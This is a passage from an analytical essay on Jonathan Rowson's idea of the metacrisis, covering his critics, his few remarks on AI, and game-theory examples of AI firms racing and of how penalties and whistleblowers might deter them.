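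Rowson doesn't explain how a belief about consciousness would lead to better decisions. He notes that over 80 per cent of the world's people identify as religious in some sense, and uses this to show how unrepresentative secular elites are. But if most people already believe there is more to the world than matter, that belief hasn't prevented the metacrisis, and governments in devout countries also produce oil. Rowson could answer that elites set society's direction, or that Kripal's view differs from much of religion, which it does, but he would still need to show what the flip would add.

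The formation is Bildung, a German word for an education that changes the person as well as what the person knows. *Why sustainable prosperity depends upon reimagining education* gives "formation" as the direct translation. In *Bildung in the 21st Century*, Rowson describes it as fulfilling one's nature or purpose in response to the challenges of a particular time and society. One of his examples is Friedrich Schiller, who thought an education in beauty might have tempered the Terror that followed the French Revolution. Rowson found this baffling as an undergraduate, but now takes it to mean that people in command of their own attention and emotions are harder to sweep up in a panic. He doesn't expect Bildung to reach everyone, but he hopes a critical mass would be enough to turn the economy towards learning instead of enrichment. He doesn't say how large that mass would have to be.

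"The fun" is Rowson's name for a different political economy. He uses it partly for the alliteration and partly as a nod to a joke that the way to save the planet is to throw a better party. Rowson says consumers are in a trance and governments keep promising growth because they can't win elections otherwise. Communities could try other ways of living and make them attractive enough that people want to join. The fun is the least developed part of his plan. *Tasting the Pickle* has a wish list that includes abundant renewable energy and a universal basic income linked to land reform, but in it Rowson also says he has no working vision of utopia and doubts people who do. He expects any transition to produce losers and conflict, possibly war.

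Rowson also seems inconsistent about the order of the three parts. He told Hagens that a new economy would first need a new cultural sensibility, but in Perspectiva's ten premises he wrote that inner and outer change are reciprocal and always happen together. The premise seems closer to the truth, since someone with two jobs and no savings has little time for Bildung, and a basic income might do more for that person's inner life than a festival.

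### The Cascade Institute's objections

In June 2024, Resilience republished a sympathetic summary of *Prefixing the World*. It prompted a reply from Thomas Homer-Dixon, who runs the Cascade Institute, and his colleague Megan Shipman, who both have a stake in the word "polycrisis". The institute published their discussion as *Mind over matter?*. Homer-Dixon called Rowson's essay important and was receptive to its emphasis on ideas, but he objected that Rowson seemed to think it was "ideas all the way down", so that mending human consciousness would eventually mend everything else. He thought Rowson was insensitive to material limits, above all to modern life's heavy dependence on the dense energy in fossil fuels.

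The objection is a good one, because if everybody's view of reality changed overnight, they would still wake up in homes that need heating and eat food grown with fertiliser made from natural gas. Rowson had written part of an answer before the two raised the point. He says in *Prefixing the World* that he isn't asking anyone to "set down our political, economic, and technological tools", only that a new economy or a new politics won't take root without some spiritual innovation beside it. In *Tasting the Pickle* he also cites the estimate that emissions must fall by 25 per cent by 2030, and to net zero by 2070, for a two-thirds chance of keeping warming to two degrees. But he uses such numbers mainly to show how stuck people are, and he lists how a better civilisation would produce, store and transport its energy among the "many questions" that remain. If Homer-Dixon means that Rowson denies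 material limits, he is wrong, but Rowson's argument does rely little on them, as Homer-Dixon says.

Shipman's main criticism was that a word which locates crises inside people "overstates the internal power that we have". She also defended description, arguing that naming a thing lets people study it, and that they have to understand it before they can act well. Rowson's text again contains a partial reply to her main criticism. In the ten premises, he accepts that self-interest, conflict and corruption will endure, and says the core problem is that no shared power exists to coordinate a response, which hardly overstates what inner change can do by itself. But in *Prefixing the World* he also writes that what lies within and between people matters "every bit as much if not more" than the systems outside them. It is easy to defend the claim that it matters as much, but Shipman was objecting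 to the claim that it matters more, and Rowson offers little evidence for that.

The two critics differed over Rowson's remark about the denial of death. Homer-Dixon thought it came close to the central issue, while Shipman asked what it meant.

They criticised a quiz in the essay most harshly. Rowson asks five yes-or-no questions and says that people who answer yes to all of them probably share his outlook, while those who answer no probably lean towards "polycrisis". Homer-Dixon called this a straw man and gave his own team's answers.

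| Rowson's question, in brief | Cascade Institute's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the world's problems have an underlying cause that people might do something about? | No |
| Do the usual remedies of those in power tend to make the problems worse? | Yes |
| Does this moment in history call for a fundamental shift in our relationship to reality? | Yes |
| Should people take care to choose accurate and edifying terms? | Yes |
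| Does the very idea of crisis get in the way of the change we need? | Perhaps, but not necessarily |

Rowson had admitted that the questions were leading, but he went further in a footnote. He wrote that polycrisis theorists don't appear to consider that existing approaches might be self-destructive, and that they give little thought to their choice of prefix. He was wrong about one of the leading groups in the field.

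The quiz turned up one real disagreement, over whether the world's problems have an underlying cause. Homer-Dixon's team thinks any search for a single cause is reductionist. Rowson calls the metacrisis a root cause "that is at once singular and plural", which lets him claim both one cause and many. If the delusion is many different errors, his view is close to the Cascade Institute's. If it is one error, he needs evidence that it came before the crises and produced them, for instance by showing that societies which read reality better have avoided them. He also grants that the underlying problem is "probably" capitalism, but then asks what capitalism is if not a bad relationship between systems, souls and society. It is hard to think of a cause that wouldn't count as a misreading of reality under a definition that wide.

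### Is modernity ending?

In his definition, Rowson attributes the delusion to the exhaustion of modernity, the era of faith in science, reason and progress. Perspectiva goes further in the first of its ten premises, stating that we are living in "a time between worlds" and calling this "an empirical claim, not just poetry". By 2024 Rowson was hedging. He told Hagens that he personally wasn't ready to say modernity was necessarily ending, though later in the same conversation he spoke of it giving way to something else.

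The following year, Rowson (2025) published four posts called "Flirting with Modernity" in his personal newsletter, *The Joyous Struggle*. The first, *Flirting with Modernity(1)*, opens with a joke about a man at a physics lecture who panics on hearing that the sun will explode in a few million years, and calms down when the professor repeats that it will be a few billion. Rowson adds that reports of modernity's death "can feel exaggerated". He distances himself from several writers he admires, including Dougald Hine and McGilchrist, even though his own account of delusion draws heavily on McGilchrist. Hine's book *At Work in the Ruins* argues that the present crisis comes from having reached the end of modernity, as Resilience's *We are all modern now* (2023) explains. Rowson says these writers' anti-modern feeling eventually goes too far for him, and he wants to speak up for the world people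 have made and for the "beauty, dignity and joy of normal life".

A week later, in The Joyous Struggle's *Flirting with Modernity(2)*, Rowson examined his own premise. He had noticed that he lacked conviction when he said "we are in a time between worlds", and felt discomfort and perhaps even vainglory. The phrase comes from Stein's historical analysis, and he did not dispute its details. He did not want to discard the idea, but he questioned its assumption that modernity is ending.

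He has also kept the word "metacrisis", and in March 2026 Perspectiva published his essay "The Metacrisis is a Spiritual Injunction". His diagnosis could still be right if modernity isn't ending, because people could go on misreading reality for centuries, but it would lose some of its urgency. Sin and *maya* are ancient ideas about a permanent human weakness, and his idea of delusion starts to look like another of them if modernity continues. The urgency would then have to come from climate change and dangerous technology, which belong to what he calls systems.

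## Rowson on AI, and whether inner change can withstand competition

AI is the obvious candidate among the dangerous technologies that could create that urgency, but Rowson has written very little about it. He mentions it only in a footnote and a couple of phrases in his two long essays on the metacrisis, though he has said somewhat more in interviews.

### What he has said about AI

The footnote is the most specific of these remarks. In *Tasting the Pickle*, written about two years before ChatGPT came out, Rowson warned about machine learning systems that seem to work even though their designers can't explain how. He called the result "intellectual debt". A bank that uses such a system to approve loans takes on a little of this debt, as does a hospital that uses one to decide who gets a scan. Rowson feared that societies would drift into leaving many decisions to software nobody understands,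 and become locked in. He thought this might be an emergency too, though "quieter and less palpable" than climate change. It's a good point, and it differs from Schmachtenberger's because the debt would build up even if companies weren't racing each other.

Chess players had to think about computers early, since one beat the world champion in 1997. Rowson and Rutt discussed AI in May 2021 as part of a conversation about Rowson's chess memoir, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP127 Jonathan Rowson on The Moves That Matter* (2021). That October he gave a two-part interview on chess and computers to the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 127*, Rowson says he had wondered what people got out of chess, which was booming online. He decided it was mostly the chance to concentrate for hours without interruption, which he considers worth having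 for its own sake. This bears on AI because the concentration is worth just as much to the player even though a phone can now beat any grandmaster.

In a list of reasons why everybody is talking about crisis, Rowson's 2023 Perspectiva essay "Prefixing the World" describes AI as "a kind of enigmatic and accelerating threat multiplier". Schmachtenberger had told Hagens nearly the same thing earlier that year, and Rowson adds nothing to it.

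The other phrase is more his own. He worries that markets and the "optimising logic of unthinking machines" could destroy people's ability to perceive intrinsic value, the worth a thing has apart from its uses. He gives no example, but a music app could illustrate the worry. The app promotes songs that listeners don't skip, musicians learn to write such songs, and people who have grown up with the app may never miss the difficult ones. In Schmachtenberger's story about the hunger agency, the soil is damaged because the target leaves it out. Rowson fears that people will stop noticing such omissions. If he is right, this is a problem for Schmachtenberger too, because people won't campaign for restraint to protect something whose value they can't perceive. But this is a psychological claim, and Rowson offers no evidence for it. Music apps also help people find obscure music they would never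 have heard on the radio.

By 2024, when Rowson spoke to Hagens on The Great Simplification, AI had become one topic in a long conversation about other things. He said that what exactly the problems of AI are was "a whole conversation", and named only misinformation and the difficulty of making sense of anything online. He was tired of hearing that AI would solve every problem and make everyone rich. These claims didn't seem true to him, and he thought they drew attention away from what needed doing. He called them "pre-tragic", a term he had learned from Stein for a cheerfulness that hasn't yet reckoned with loss. He was criticizing the optimists' mood, and didn't discuss whether AI would in fact deliver benefits such as cheap energy.

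In the same conversation he quoted his colleague Ivo Mensch, a former Zen monk, who says the challenge in an age of AI is "to make consciousness relevant". Rowson doubted that AI would ever be conscious, though he said he could be wrong. He didn't explain what Mensch's phrase would mean in practice. One reading is that if software with no inner life can do most of what people are valued for, people will need to value experience for other reasons. Chess players have managed this. It's harder for a translator whose clients have switched to software, because translators, unlike chess players, have to compete with the machine.

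### How he reads Schmachtenberger

Rowson treats Schmachtenberger as an ally with a different emphasis. Writing for Perspectiva, he says Schmachtenberger uses "metacrisis" in a "slightly" different way. In Rowson's account, this use involves seeing each problem as widely as possible, so that a naive solution doesn't cause harm elsewhere, and understanding the generator functions behind catastrophic risk. Rowson then groups Schmachtenberger with Stein, among people whose diagnosis gives others something to work on.

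Rowson had been more precise in *Tasting the Pickle*, where he presents the generator functions as a sharper version of the 1970s argument about limits to growth, with more emphasis on technology. That description understates the role of rivalry, since two countries with unlimited resources could still have an arms race.

Rowson's favourite remark of Schmachtenberger's is that people who have the destructive power of gods need the wisdom of bodhisattvas, who in Buddhism seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings. Schmachtenberger had spoken of "Bodhisattva engineering" in a 2020 interview with the podcaster Eric Weinstein. Rowson found the term amusing and close to a contradiction, but he thought it described the purpose of the worldwide education in wisdom that Stein calls for, and might attract money for it. He says it "distantly" inspired some of his own organisation's practical work.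 Rowson thus reads a remark about dangerous technology as a case for education. That reading is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't address what happens to bodhisattvas whose neighbours have the weapons but lack the wisdom.

Rowson relies on Schmachtenberger most heavily in the second of the ten premises he wrote for Perspectiva. In its heading he claims that collapse is inevitable and transformation possible, and he cites the generator functions in support. But the argument he borrows is that the world as we know it will almost certainly end unless people change those drivers. Rowson says this is hard, but doesn't say it is impossible, and further down he calls a large-scale collapse only "a distinct possibility". He also seems to mean something milder by collapse than Schmachtenberger does. The world he describes as failing to adapt is that of the post-war settlement, with its nation-states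 and supposedly free markets, which could end without civilisation destroying itself.

Rowson doesn't follow Schmachtenberger's work very closely. When Hagens brought up a long new paper on progress from Schmachtenberger's institute on The Great Simplification, Rowson said he hadn't read it, but that Hagens's summary sounded right to him.

### An afternoon in Oxford

Rowson and Schmachtenberger have no published debate about whether inner change can survive competition. The nearest thing is *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, Schmachtenberger's Oxford conversation with McGilchrist and Vervaeke. McGilchrist is a reasonable stand-in for Rowson, who relies on his ideas. According to the page that presents the conversation, the three happened to be free on the same afternoon and had barely prepared.

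About an hour into *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, Schmachtenberger made the same argument as in his plough story. In a viewer's heavily cut version, his example was Native Americans, whose connection to nature didn't protect them from people with better weapons. McGilchrist agreed that the way out had to involve restraint, and suggested that convincing about three per cent of people might be enough. Schmachtenberger pointed out that McGilchrist had just conceded that some people defect. Convincing three per cent isn't enough if one defector can drag everybody back into the contest.

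Vervaeke gave a better reply, which was that some people care more about belonging to a just world than about what they can gain right now, and most game theory leaves them out. His example was having children, which people do for the sake of meaning even though it makes their daily lives less pleasant. Schmachtenberger answered that he had little interest in promoting wisdom if it was always going to lose. He said that wisdom has to bind power, which itself takes power, and that wise people who refuse to acquire any are handing the world to the ruthless. McGilchrist accepted that the wise need to be watchful, but feared that they would stop being wise if they pursued power, and he asked Schmachtenberger how he would make his idea work.

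Schmachtenberger also worried about scale. In the full transcript of *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, he says wisdom always belongs to a particular person and moment, while anything that spreads across the world tends to become standardized and abstract. Yet the rivalry between the US and China is global, so purely local wisdom can't deal with it.

He then asked what the others would do if an education minister offered to teach wisdom throughout the school years. Vervaeke, a career academic, thought the existing system would co-opt the reform unless communities were already living by such practices. Schmachtenberger agreed that schools that train children for the market are limited in what they can achieve, and said that "to change anything, you have to change everything". He added that the changes must come in some order, but nobody proposed one. McGilchrist proposed freeing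 teachers from bureaucracy and reckoned that about 80 per cent of the management in schools, hospitals and universities could go tomorrow, though even then pupils would graduate into the same job market.

Schmachtenberger doubted that education in wisdom can work while nothing protects it from people who don't share that wisdom, though he didn't say it can't work at all. At the end he admitted that he and Rowson hadn't fully answered how to break the feedback loops that lead to "futures nobody wants".

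Rowson's chess career slightly supports Schmachtenberger's view. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he peaked at 139th in the world and stopped competing at about 29. He had played several of the very best players, and one difference he noticed was their single-minded focus on winning. He was more interested in what chess meant, and felt more himself when he thought about that. This interest probably made him a better writer, but it didn't help him win tournaments. He was free to leave and do something else, which a country in an arms race can't do.

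### Collective individuation

Rowson's answer to problems of this kind is collective individuation. Carl Jung used "individuation" to mean becoming a distinct person rather than a product of one's surroundings. Rowson adds that people should do this in response to what their time and community need. He said on The Great Simplification that the question to ask is "what am I called upon to be?"

Rowson reaches the idea through a practical problem that Dougald Hine pointed out to him. People at conferences always ask "What should we do?", but they can't act together because each has left behind the colleagues and networks they could act with. In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson concludes that only particular individuals can answer the question. When one of them asks what to do, part of his reply is "You tell me." He thinks people should do what they are best at, where it helps most, alongside others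 doing the same. He expects most of the world to remain easy to manipulate, but hopes that a critical mass will learn to act on their own judgement.

This is better advice than telling everyone to recycle, but it is incomplete as an answer to competition because callings can conflict. An engineer might sincerely feel called to make sure that a responsible company builds powerful AI before a reckless one does, and an engineer at the rival company might feel the same. Both would be responding to the needs of their time as they saw them, and their work would still drive the race between the companies.

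The "collective" half is supposed to deal with this. Rowson relies here on Elinor Ostrom, whose work he says shows that solutions to collective action problems are as real as the problems. On The Jim Rutt Show he concluded from it that institutions should bring out the best in people, and complained that social theorists treat people as fixed when they can grow. He told Hagens that communities get by on "trust and trade-offs and rituals".

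They also rely on fines. In *Governing the Commons*, the book Rowson cites, Ostrom describes Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers shared mountain pasture for centuries. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. The villagers presumably trusted one another, but they also had a local official who counted the cows, fined farmers who broke the rule, and kept half of each fine.

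They also knew they would all be back next summer, and expecting to meet again can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the two AI firms from the earlier example play repeatedly, and each is careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast for good. A firm that goes fast first gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Going fast first therefore pays only if the chance of another round, each time, is below one in three. Farmers can be fairly sure of another summer. But if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI would stay ahead forever, there is no next round, and much of what makes cooperation work in Ostrom's villages is missing.

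### What a penalty needs

Rowson doesn't assume that everybody will behave well. He heads the last of his premises for Perspectiva with a joke that would-be angels can still learn from the mafia. Another premise concerns "hyperagency", the power to set the conditions under which other people choose. An ordinary agent can improve a bad school, he says, while a hyperagent can create a new school system. He wants ordinary people to have this power, as well as billionaires and heads of state.

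In the two-firm example, an agent picks careful or fast. A hyperagent changes the numbers. The fine of 2 from the earlier example does this, and the full table looks like this:

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Being careful is now the better choice for both firms, and neither needs to be wise to choose it. Even entirely selfish firms should welcome the penalty, because each ends up with 3 instead of 1.

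The table assumes that a firm that goes fast is always penalized. Without a penalty, going fast earns a firm exactly one extra point whatever the other firm does, so a penalty of 2 deters it only if it expects to be caught more than half the time. Somebody has to be able to inspect the company, know what counts as fast, and impose the penalty.

A willing government can do all of this to its own companies. It can also impose tariffs on a rival country or refuse to sell it chips, but these measures hurt its own companies too, and a government that is itself racing is not a credible enforcer of limits on others. An international inspectorate would need access that great powers seldom grant. Rowson worries about this lack of a shared power, but he has no proposal for creating one.

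To see what inner change would add, suppose first that there is no penalty. After a retreat, the head of Firm A has a conscience about going fast, which now feels as bad as losing 1.5 points, so A is careful whatever B does. B's head hasn't changed, and B goes fast. Each firm got 1 before the retreat, but now A gets 0 and B gets 4. This illustrates Schmachtenberger's objection that a change of heart on one side rewards the other. If both heads had changed, each firm would get 3, but neither can count on the other changing.

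Inner change looks more useful lower down in the company. Suppose there is a penalty for going fast, Firm B is secretly doing so, and a hundred of its employees know. If each independently has a three per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent, well above the 50 per cent needed for the penalty to deter cheating. So McGilchrist's three per cent might be enough to expose a cheating firm, even though they can't win a race. The firm can respond by hiring for loyalty and telling fewer people. If only ten employees know, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, too low to deter cheating. The three per cent also need somebody to report to, so their conscience makes an enforcer more effective but doesn't replace one.

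It might also help rivals agree on a penalty in the first place. Rowson described one such exercise on The Great Simplification. While he was at the RSA, a climate campaigner who felt uneasy about attacking oil companies joined a workshop where other people represented the parties to the conflict. When the facilitator asked the man representing fossil fuels to say "I am evil", he said it felt like nonsense, but "I am the past" felt about right. Rowson says this relieved the campaigner, and he thinks most people in such industries are stuck in a system they didn't design. Schmachtenberger describes multipolar traps the same way, and negotiators who saw each other like this might find it easier to strike a deal. The exercise can't show whether they would keep to it, because none of the participants actually sold oil.

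Chess organisers have had to solve a version of this problem. Any player could win more games by secretly consulting a computer. Most don't want to because, as Rowson says, they play for the sake of thinking. But a few cheats could ruin a tournament for everyone else, so organisers search players for hidden devices and ban those they catch cheating. Players' love of the game gives them a reason to accept the searches. A chess federation can expel a player, but no one has that kind of authority over the governments and companies building AI.
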